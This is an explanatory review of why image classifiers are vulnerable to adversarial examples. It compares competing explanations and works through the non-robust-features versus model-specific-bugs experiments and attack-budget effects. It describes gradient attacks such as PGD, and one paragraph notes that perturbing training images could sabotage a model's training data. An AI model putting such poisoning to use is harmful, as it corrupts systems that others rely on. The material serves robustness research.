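# Is adversarial vulnerability one phenomenon or several with distinct causes?

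## What are adversarial examples, and what explanations compete?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a machine-learning model err. The attacker usually starts with an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a dog, and makes a change too small for a person to notice that causes the model to label it an ostrich. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, also describe attacks on systems that detect objects, track them through video or divide a scene into regions. They counted more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since their previous survey, which covered work up to 2018.

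Researchers broadly agree on how to produce adversarial examples but disagree on why they exist. Proposed causes include the mathematical form of the models, the training data or procedure, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. If every case has the same cause, removing it would protect all models, but if there are several causes, a defence may stop one kind of failure without affecting the others.

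### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of k labels. For an image, x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so n = 3,072. Research in this field also often uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

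A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a score for every label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, written together as θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network gives the true label y less probability. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how the loss would change with each weight and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss.

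Some limit on the change is necessary, since anyone can get the answer "ostrich" by swapping the dog for an ostrich. The usual limit is on the norm, or size, of the perturbation δ, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. The ℓp norms share one formula:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes. As p grows without limit, the formula tends to the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that changed. The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. Moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of digital images, has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white has an ℓ2 length of √3, or about 1.73. The two changes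 are almost the same size in ℓ2, but the single-pixel change is about 32 times as large in ℓ∞, while its ℓ0 size is 1 pixel compared with 1,024 for the other change.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses the customary ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 for colour images but lowers it to 3/255 for a set of greyscale tissue images so that the distortion does not change what the images show. Choosing a budget therefore assumes that perturbations within it leave the true label, as people would judge it, unchanged, though no theorem guarantees this.

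Once a budget is in place, researchers can score a model by its robust error, the probability that an input has at least one wrong answer within reach:

robust error = Pr over (x, y) [ some δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error, which can never be lower than ordinary test error because δ = 0 fits within any budget. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) define robust error geometrically as the probability that d(x, E) is less than ε, where E is the set of all inputs the model gets wrong and d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest of them. The two definitions agree as long as no perturbation within the budget changes the true label.

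Nobody can check every possible δ, so researchers search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent, or PGD, as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each round of projected gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves every value by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Madry et al. started the search from up to 100,000 random points around single images and ended at nearly the same loss each time, so they doubt that another gradient-based attack would do much better.

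However, accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where PGD fails. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as the de facto standard for this reason, and RobustBench as the public leaderboard built on it. It also repeats an earlier warning from Carlini and colleagues that testing at one fixed budget can make a failed attack look like real robustness.

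The main defence, adversarial training, uses the attack as part of the training. The model learns from attacked images that carry their correct labels, and the quantity it minimises is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training uses PGD for the inner maximization and gradient descent for the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images accurately. Their CIFAR-10 model classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

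### The discovery and the first guess

Attacks on classifiers are older than modern neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got past a linear spam filter by altering the text of e-mails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that the alteration could be surprisingly small. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network return it, and they succeeded on every image they tried, with every network. For AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, the typical change per pixel value was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They named these inputs "adversarial examples" and reported that some of them also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. The success of an attack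 built on one model against another is called transfer.

They tentatively suggested that the wrong answers may sit in tiny pockets that a random test almost never hits but that lie next to nearly every image, much as the rational numbers lie next to every real number while taking up none of the number line's length. The analogy fits, but it doesn't explain how training would produce such pockets, and the later explanations are attempts to do so.

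### The explanations

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial vulnerability to models behaving almost linearly. A linear model scores an input by the weighted sum w·x. An attacker who may change each input value by up to ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of values even though ε stays fixed. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an attack with ε = 8/255 moves the score by about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels and moves it by about 1.7m if the weights have equal magnitude. Deep networks are not linear, but designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and on this account the networks share the weakness. If local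 linearity is the cause, a single gradient step should do nearly as much damage as a long search, and models whose response fades far from the training examples, such as radial basis function networks, should resist attack.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this argument unconvincing because the ordinary score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's share of the total stays the same however many pixels there are. In their alternative, the natural images of a data set occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and the boundary between two classes crosses the sheet and extends beyond it. A boundary tilted until it lies almost flat against the sheet still divides the images on the sheet correctly, but a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

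Tanay and Griffin showed that a linear classifier's boundary can tilt much closer to the data with almost no change in test accuracy. If the data's variance is a million times smaller along one direction than along another, tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers but cuts the typical distance to the boundary to roughly a sixth. They expect this tilt when regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small during training, is too weak to stop the model from using low-variance directions to fit its last few training examples. Successful perturbations should then point along those directions.

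A different line of thought puts the cause in high-dimensional space itself. Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task in which the model must say on which of two concentric spheres a point lies. On a sphere in many dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever equator one picks; mathematicians call this concentration of measure. To keep a model's errors as far as possible from everything else, one would gather them in a cap around a pole, yet even a small cap reaches almost down to the equator. For a model with accuracy p in n dimensions the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

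Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With n = 500 and 1% error, that is about 0.10, on a sphere of radius 1 where two random points are about 1.4 apart. Nothing about the model enters the formula except its error rate. So two models with equal test error should be about equally vulnerable, whatever their design, and on this data set the only way to gain much robustness is to make fewer errors.

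It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, summarise a related 2018 proof by Shafahi and colleagues: adversarial examples are hard to avoid if a model has no "don't know" option and the data are not too tightly concentrated. Natural images may well be too tightly concentrated for this to apply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical cases by itself.

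Another possible cause is too little training data. A model that estimates a pattern from limited samples gets every coordinate slightly wrong. On an ordinary input these small errors largely cancel and accuracy stays high, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them add up. Serban and colleagues report a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that learning to be robust can take significantly more samples than learning to be accurate. They also report a result by Culina and colleagues that, for classifiers with a flat boundary and a wide class of attackers, robustness does not increase the number of samples needed. The explanation therefore depends on the kind of model and data. Where it holds, an adversarially trained model should be robust on its training images and much less robust on new ones, and more data should close that gap without changes to the model or training method.

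In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on average over the whole data set but that a change within the budget can reverse. A faint texture that goes with one class of animal would be an example. A model trained only for accuracy has no reason to avoid such features, so an attacker who rewrites the texture gives the model real evidence for the wrong class. If this explanation is right, a new network trained only on images perturbed towards a wrong label, and given that label, should classify ordinary, unperturbed images correctly. A model-specific adversarial example, by contrast, exploits some accident of one trained network, and training another network on it should not help that network classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases adversarial bugs, and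 treats bugs and non-robust features as two populations that can occur in the same model.

Another possible explanation is that some training labels are wrong. Large data sets contain mislabelled images, and a network with enough capacity will interpolate the training data, meaning it fits every example exactly, including the mislabelled ones. To fit a cat mislabelled as a dog, the network must classify a region around that cat as "dog". The region may hold almost no natural images, so test accuracy hardly suffers, but with enough such regions many ordinary cats end up near one. If this explanation is right, robust error should rise with the share of wrong labels even while ordinary accuracy stays nearly level, and attacks should move images towards the mislabelled ones.

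Another explanation is that adversarial examples result from the training procedure. Many settings of the weights usually fit a data set equally well, and gradient descent favours some of them over others. According to this explanation, it tends towards networks that separate the training examples by a wide margin in score relative to the size of their weights, but the boundary of such a network can still run close to the data in the space of images. Serban and colleagues describe an early, related proposal by Rozsa and colleagues that once a network classifies an image correctly, the gradient from that image shrinks, so training stops before it has pushed the boundary away. In the spheres task, Gilmer and colleagues started one small network from weights that made no errors, and further training brought adversarial examples back while the average loss kept falling. The distinctive prediction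 of this explanation is that a robust network of the same size exists for the same data, but ordinary training fails to reach it.

The superposition explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the way a network represents concepts. A layer with a thousand units can represent many more than a thousand concepts if it assigns each a direction, but the directions then have to overlap. On ordinary inputs, few concepts are active at once, so the overlap does little harm. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated concepts, each of which changes the activation of the concept that decides the label a little. If this is right, vulnerability should increase with the amount of overlap, which researchers can in principle measure from the network's internals without running an attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a random direction within a layer of their networks was as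 easy to interpret as a single unit, which fits this explanation.

The last candidate explanation concerns the perceptual manifold of a class, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to that class, whether or not they look natural. For a human, the set of possible images of a dog is small and has few independent directions of variation. For a network, the corresponding set may have nearly as many dimensions as the image space itself. Flat sets through the origin roughly illustrate why this matters. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector's distance from a 20-dimensional flat set is about 0.997 of the vector's length, but its distance from a 3,000-dimensional one is only about 0.15 of that length. If each class's set is that large, a small change can move almost any image into any class. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen their networks give confident labels to random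 noise. This explanation resembles the sphere argument but does not require the model to make any errors on natural data. If it is right, robust accuracy should fall as the dimension of these sets rises, even across very different models.

Li and colleagues tested other explanations, including whether requiring a classifier's probabilities to add up to one pushes it into confident mistakes, and whether having more categories makes attacks easier. Serban and colleagues discuss the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin sheet on which natural inputs lie, and find the evidence insufficient. Adversarial examples don't have to lie off the manifold in the spheres task, because Gilmer and colleagues found some while searching only among points on the spheres.

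### What "one phenomenon" could mean

People who ask whether all this is one phenomenon may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

Someone who asks whether adversarial vulnerability is one phenomenon may be asking about its definition. Under the formula that counts every mislabeled input within the perturbation budget, it is one phenomenon by construction. But that formula covers only part of what researchers study. Akhtar and colleagues point out that it leaves out conspicuous stickers placed in a scene and images generated from scratch that look normal to people. They add a broader definition, based on the set of images that humans would accept as correct inputs for a given answer. The broader the definition, the less it helps explain why the failures happen.

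They may instead be asking about the cause, a factor whose removal, with the rest held fixed, removes or reduces the vulnerability. Or they may be asking about the remedy, whether one defence works on everything. A shared remedy doesn't imply a shared cause, since paracetamol lowers a fever whether a virus or a bacterium caused it. Adversarial training may work the same way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that it protects against model-specific bugs as well as encouraging more robust features.

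One definition can also cover adversarial examples that call for different treatment. Tanay and Griffin sorted the adversarial examples of linear classifiers by how a better classifier would deal with them. Some affect even the simple rule that assigns an input to the class with the nearest average. Others come with a gain in accuracy, so removing them would lower it. The strongest come from a tilt in the decision boundary that doesn't improve accuracy, and proper regularisation removes them.

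Two explanations can both be true if each identifies a cause that is sufficient under different conditions. Wrong labels might make a network vulnerable on a data set with no non-robust features, and non-robust features might do so on a data set whose labels are all correct. Explanations can also address different parts of the question. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on the spheres task whose boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. With unlimited data, it learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million examples, more than 300 of the coefficients were wrong and attacks succeeded, even though 20 million random test points revealed no errors. In this case, the shortage of data explains why the network made errors, and the geometry explains why those errors were so close to other points.

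Some of the explanations conflict. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin describe a linear classifier on 10,000-pixel images that has none, so the two claims cannot both be true as written.

Establishing a cause requires intervening on it. Li and colleagues point out that higher robustness after a defence is not proof that the defence fixed the factor it was meant to fix. The defence literature often overlooks this. Researchers should also check that robustness falls when they make the factor worse. The most telling evidence on whether there is one cause or several is an intervention that removes one kind of failure and leaves another, since removing a single shared cause should weaken both.

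Such a result doesn't settle whether the failures have distinct causes. The intervention may have removed the factor only in part, leaving harder cases of the same kind of failure, or the attack may have been too weak to find the failures that seemed to vanish. The evidence for distinct causes is much stronger when a second intervention produces the opposite pattern and both patterns hold at several perturbation budgets and against strong attacks.

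For each explanation, the table lists a prediction that distinguishes it from the others and the change an experimenter would make to test it while holding everything else fixed.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | One gradient step does nearly as much damage as a long search | Use units whose response fades away from the training data |
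| Boundary tilting | Perturbations point along directions in which the data barely vary | Remove those directions, or regularise more strongly |
| Concentration of measure | Models with equal test error are about equally vulnerable, whatever their design | Lower the test error |
| Too little data | Adversarially trained models are robust on training images and much less so on new ones | Add data |
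| Non-robust features | A network trained only on perturbed images with the attacker's labels classifies ordinary images correctly | Remove the reversible patterns from the training images |
| Memorised wrong labels | Robust error climbs with the share of wrong labels while ordinary accuracy barely moves | Correct the labels, or stop training before the network fits them |
| Bias of gradient training | A robust network of the same size fits the same data, and ordinary training misses it | Change the optimiser or the starting weights |
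| Superposition | Vulnerability follows the overlap between concepts inside the network | Give the network more dimensions per concept |
| High-dimensional perceptual manifolds | Across models, robust accuracy falls as the dimension of each class's set of confident inputs rises | Shrink those sets, including far from natural images |

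## Do perturbations exploit patterns in the data or faults of one trained network?

Training a new network only on perturbed images with the attacker's labels tests whether the perturbations exploit non-robust features of the data or accidents of one trained network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and the new network learned to classify ordinary images. Within three months, other researchers had reproduced the result, and one of them had built perturbations for which it does not hold.

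### What counts as a non-robust feature

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

usefulness = average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ]

Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has done their worst:

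robust usefulness = average over (x, y) of [ min over δ within the budget of y · f(x + δ) ]

If the second number stays above zero, the feature is robust. If a useful feature's second number is negative, the feature is non-robust.

Suppose each input consists of two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They separate the classes equally well, and each has a usefulness of 0.89. But if an attacker can change a measurement by 0.2, the first has a robust usefulness of 0.72 and the second −0.89. The most accurate classifier uses both measurements and is right 99.8% of the time, but a change of about 0.2 is enough to move a typical input to its decision boundary. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 97.7%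 of the time, and moving a typical input to its boundary takes a change of 1.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem, for two normal distributions with a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction. The fragile direction here also predicts the labels of new inputs, whereas the low-variance directions in Tanay and Griffin's account only help a network fit its last few training examples.

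### Training on wrong labels alone

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it classified 95.3% of test images correctly. They then ran 100 steps of PGD on every training image to push it towards the next class on the list, so birds moved towards "cat" and deer towards "dog". The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, less than a third of the ℓ2 size of the change that turns one black pixel white. They relabelled each image as the class the attack had aimed for, so to a person every label in the new training set is wrong. Finally, they trained a new network on this set from random weights, and it correctly classified 43.7% of unaltered test images, scored against their true labels.

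Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The new training set labels bird pictures "cat", so a network that learned from the visible content would call test birds cats and score close to zero. To get 43.7%, the network must have learned some other pattern that goes with "cat" in both the perturbed images and real photographs of cats. Only the perturbations could have put that pattern into the training images. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against shifted test labels, where "cat" is the right answer for a bird, it got 16.2%.

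As a control, they repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network as the source of the perturbations. Perturbations within the budget rarely change such a network's answer, so they add little that predicts the new label. The retrained network scored 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones. The main result also held on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, where training on shifted labels gave 64.4% accuracy and ordinary training gave 96.6%. The CIFAR-10 network scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to check for overfitting to the original one.

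In another version, Ilyas and colleagues picked each target class at random, which raised the CIFAR-10 score to 63.3%. This score is harder to interpret because random labels allow robust features to leak into the data. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature averages zero under both labels. The attack then moves the average to +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", and a new network could use that difference to tell cats from dogs.

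In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leak by training a linear model on ten provably robust features alone. With random labels, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set, which is a lower bound on what robust features contribute. With shifted labels, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing. The shifted-label experiment is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower score.

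Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each reimplemented and reproduced the experiment. The article appeared in the online journal Distill, which had invited six comments on the paper.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, for only two passes over CIFAR-10, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unperturbed images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace attributes both this result and the original one to distillation, in which a model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's behaviour. If so,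 the retrained network in the original experiment learned about the first network, and the perturbations were just one way of passing on that information.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this restates their own hypothesis. The effect still appears when the second network has a different architecture, so the second network must be recovering the first one's features rather than its weights. If those features did not work on real images, a network that copied them would not work on real images either.

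The reply seems right, and Wallace's toy example helps show why. A small network memorised random labels for 32 points, and a second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, gave 23 of those points their original labels. Because the labels were random, the boundary it recovered could not predict anything about new points. Ilyas and colleagues tested on images that neither of their networks had trained on, so a copied boundary could score well only if it reflected patterns that hold across CIFAR-10.

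They also ran an experiment that removes non-robust features from the data. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The new image keeps x's label and, ideally, only the patterns in x that the robust network uses.

Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.40% ordinary accuracy and 48.20% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. At the same budget, ordinary training on the original images gives 4.49% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gives 82.48%. Removing the suspected cause therefore greatly reduced the vulnerability but did not eliminate it. When Ilyas and colleagues instead matched the responses of a standard network, training on the resulting images gave 87.68% ordinary accuracy and almost no robustness.

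*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) used datasets of this kind to track what networks learn during training. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), networks mostly learned non-robust features under ordinary training. Adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened the robust ones.

### An attack that fools one network only

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to fool one network without using any pattern that other networks share. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may well make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and to any network blue is some evidence of a plane. To keep such evidence out, he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

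L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks, and y is the true label. The first term draws f towards the wrong class. The second term grows when the other ten stop recognising the right one. Otherwise the attack works like PGD.

Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the attack had not used, and counted how often it predicted the attacker's target class. He then repeated the retraining experiment with shifted labels.

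| Attack | Fools the network under attack | Fools a new network | Retrained network's accuracy, true labels | Retrained network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

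The network trained on his images learned from their visible content to label birds as cats, and it failed on ordinary test images. The perturbations gave it no pattern it could use to recognise real cats.

Besides keeping shared evidence out, the second term may add evidence for the true class, because it lowers the ten networks' loss on that class. In the retraining set this evidence comes with the wrong label, which could explain part of the gap between 23.7% and 2.5%. The transfer figures don't depend on retraining, though. The perturbations fool their target 98.6% of the time but make a new network predict the same class 0.8% of the time, so they exploit something peculiar to the target.

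Nakkiran's PGD results also differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues. In his ℓ∞ experiment, the retrained network followed the visible content more often than the hidden pattern, 40.4% against 23.7%. In the original experiment, the retrained network followed the hidden pattern more often, 43.7% against 16.2%. The two experiments used different perturbation budgets and networks, and Ilyas and colleagues ran their attack for 100 steps, while Nakkiran ran his for ten.

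The difference matters for estimating how much of a PGD perturbation consists of useful features. Nakkiran suspected that PGD adds some because the gradient has a component that points towards real members of the target class. Engstrom and colleagues answered that if PGD added only a few useful features this way, a retrained network would still rely mostly on visible content, and their retrained network did not. The one in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment did, so their answer applies to some attack settings but not others.

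Nakkiran also pointed out that the retraining experiment could be used to sabotage training data. Because the numbering of the classes is arbitrary, the experiment should work just as well if an attacker perturbs every image towards the next class and leaves the true labels in place. By the original figures, the trained network would then assign 43.7% of ordinary images to the previous class, calling cats birds and dogs deer, for example.

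### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran declined to use Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature because he considers it vacuous. He argues that for any robust feature f, there is a non-robust function that agrees with f on all natural data. For example, a function could equal f on natural images and −f everywhere else. It would predict the label as well as f does, but even the smallest step away from the natural images would reverse its sign. Every data set with a robust feature therefore also has non-robust ones, so we learn nothing specific about a data set from their existence.

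Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, met a similar difficulty with linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. A linear feature's robust usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty: the perturbation budget times the size of the weights, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Goh broke CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks and frogs into their main directions of variation and plotted the usefulness and robustness of each. The finer patterns were less useful and less robust, and no direction was clearly both useful and non-robust.

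Goh built useful but fragile features in two ways. In the first, he added up many fragile patterns, each only weakly predictive of the label, until their sum was useful. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. In the second, he mixed a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets the definition because an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part, but all of its predictive value comes from the robust part. Goh calls this a contaminated feature and regards it as a flaw in the definition.

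The shifted-label experiment separates non-robust features from contaminated ones better than the definition does. If the network had relied on contaminated features, the attack would have altered only their useless part and left the robust part unchanged. The retrained network would then have linked the robust part with the wrong class and failed on the test set. Ilyas and colleagues make this argument and accept that their framework doesn't quite match the intuitive idea of a non-robust feature. Their evidence supports a narrower, practical definition, in which a non-robust feature is a pattern that an attack within the budget can insert and that then helps a new network classify unaltered images.

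The paper's title can be read as the stronger claim that adversarial examples are never bugs, and Nakkiran says many people read it that way. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim this, or that vulnerability comes only from the data. They claimed that fixing the faults of individual models will not be enough while the data also contain useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's attack in a footnote to the original paper as an example of another source of adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues also accept that Nakkiran demonstrated a fault with his artificial task of telling black images from white ones, in which a network becomes fragile by fitting wrong labels.

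### Do non-robust features help other kinds of learning?

The networks in all of these experiments learned from labelled images (supervised learning). Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, think this is too narrow a test of whether a feature is useful. If someone stamped a small square on every training picture of a cat, a network could use the square to classify those pictures, but the square would not be a feature of cats. They propose that a truly useful feature should help a network whichever way it learns.

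Li and colleagues tried three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond alike to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to restore pictures from noise. They used the feature-matching procedure of the companion experiment to make one set of training images with robust features and another with non-robust features. After training each network on these images, they fitted a linear classifier to its outputs and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieves with natural images.

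Across the three methods and supervised learning, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. The corresponding figures from Ilyas and colleagues, for supervised learning alone, were 0.854 and 0.823. Non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to supervised learning, where they gave 18.71% accuracy, compared with 60.02% in contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

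Li and colleagues also doubted the robust features. They used a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ attacks to build a new version of the filtered data, then tested networks trained on it with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. A supervised network kept 3.52% robust accuracy, and the worst of the four methods kept 0.23%. The original ℓ2 result held up better. Robust accuracy was 18.93% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, compared with the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. But the ℓ2 result depended heavily on routine training choices. In one comparison, removing random flips and crops of the training images lowered it from 19.49% to 8.24%. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the data are not the only source of vulnerability, which Engstrom and colleagues had already granted.

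This objection does not refute the shifted-label experiment. Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, and their analogy with a planted mark fails because a planted square predicts the label only in pictures to which someone has added it. The patterns in the original experiment predicted the labels of untouched photographs, so those photographs must contain them.

A pattern in the data can be of little use to some training methods. Contrastive learning, for example, discards whatever differs between altered copies of a picture, and the alterations may destroy faint patterns. Engstrom and colleagues suggested in 2019 that some architectures might be unable to learn the useful non-robust features in a data set. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the training method matters in the same way.

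### Both kinds exist, in unknown proportions

Together, Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, even for networks of similar design trained on the same images. Their experiments don't show how common each kind is. The 43.7% is the accuracy of a retrained network, not the share of adversarial examples that use real features. A single perturbation may also exploit both real features and bugs. Nakkiran calls bugs abundant, but he found his using ten extra networks and a purpose-built loss. Bugs could be common among all possible perturbations and still rare among those that an ordinary attack finds.

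To estimate the proportions, researchers need a measure for individual adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a metric for how much a sample relies on features of the data. It links the remaining vulnerability to sharp regions, where the loss changes abruptly.

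## Does the cause change with the size and type of the perturbation?

An attacker with a small enough perturbation budget may be unable to change the useful patterns in an image and may have to exploit faults specific to one network. Jennifer Crawford and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by scoring each successful attack on how much it changes the outputs of other networks trained for the same task.

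### A score for each attack

For every network they attacked, Crawford and colleagues trained four more with the same design, data and training procedure but different random starting weights. They then averaged the label probabilities of these four companions. A perturbation that rewrites a pattern useful for the task should change this average a good deal, while one that exploits an accident of the attacked network should hardly affect it. The score is

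score = JS( F(x), F(x + δ) ) / average of JS( F(a), F(b) )

Here F is the averaged output of the companions, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is an average over pairs of natural images, with a from the true class and b from the attacker's target class. Dividing by it adjusts for the larger distances that confident networks give between any two classes. If F differs by 0.8, on average, between a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, an attack that turns "dog" into "cat" and shifts F by 0.04 scores 0.05. A score near 1 means that the perturbation shifted F about as far as replacing the dog with a real cat would.

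Crawford and colleagues checked the score against two properties that useful patterns should have. One is that a new network can learn from them. When they repeated the retraining experiment with shifted labels, training on ordinary PGD images gave 33.4% accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images. Training on images from Nakkiran's attack, which is designed not to fool other networks, gave 7.8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing.

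Useful patterns should also survive the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label after such changes. Only 3.9% of the images from Nakkiran's attack kept it, while 85.7% of the images from that attack went back to their true label.

### Small budgets and large ones

The main experiment used 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget and a randomly chosen target class. The table gives robust accuracy and the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, meaning they barely moved the companions. The adversarially trained network was trained on attacks of up to 8/255.

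| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network, robust accuracy | Standard network, attacks scoring below 0.10 | Adversarially trained network, robust accuracy | Adversarially trained network, attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
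| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the standard network are model-specific at 1/255, but almost none are at 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the model-specific share also fell, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

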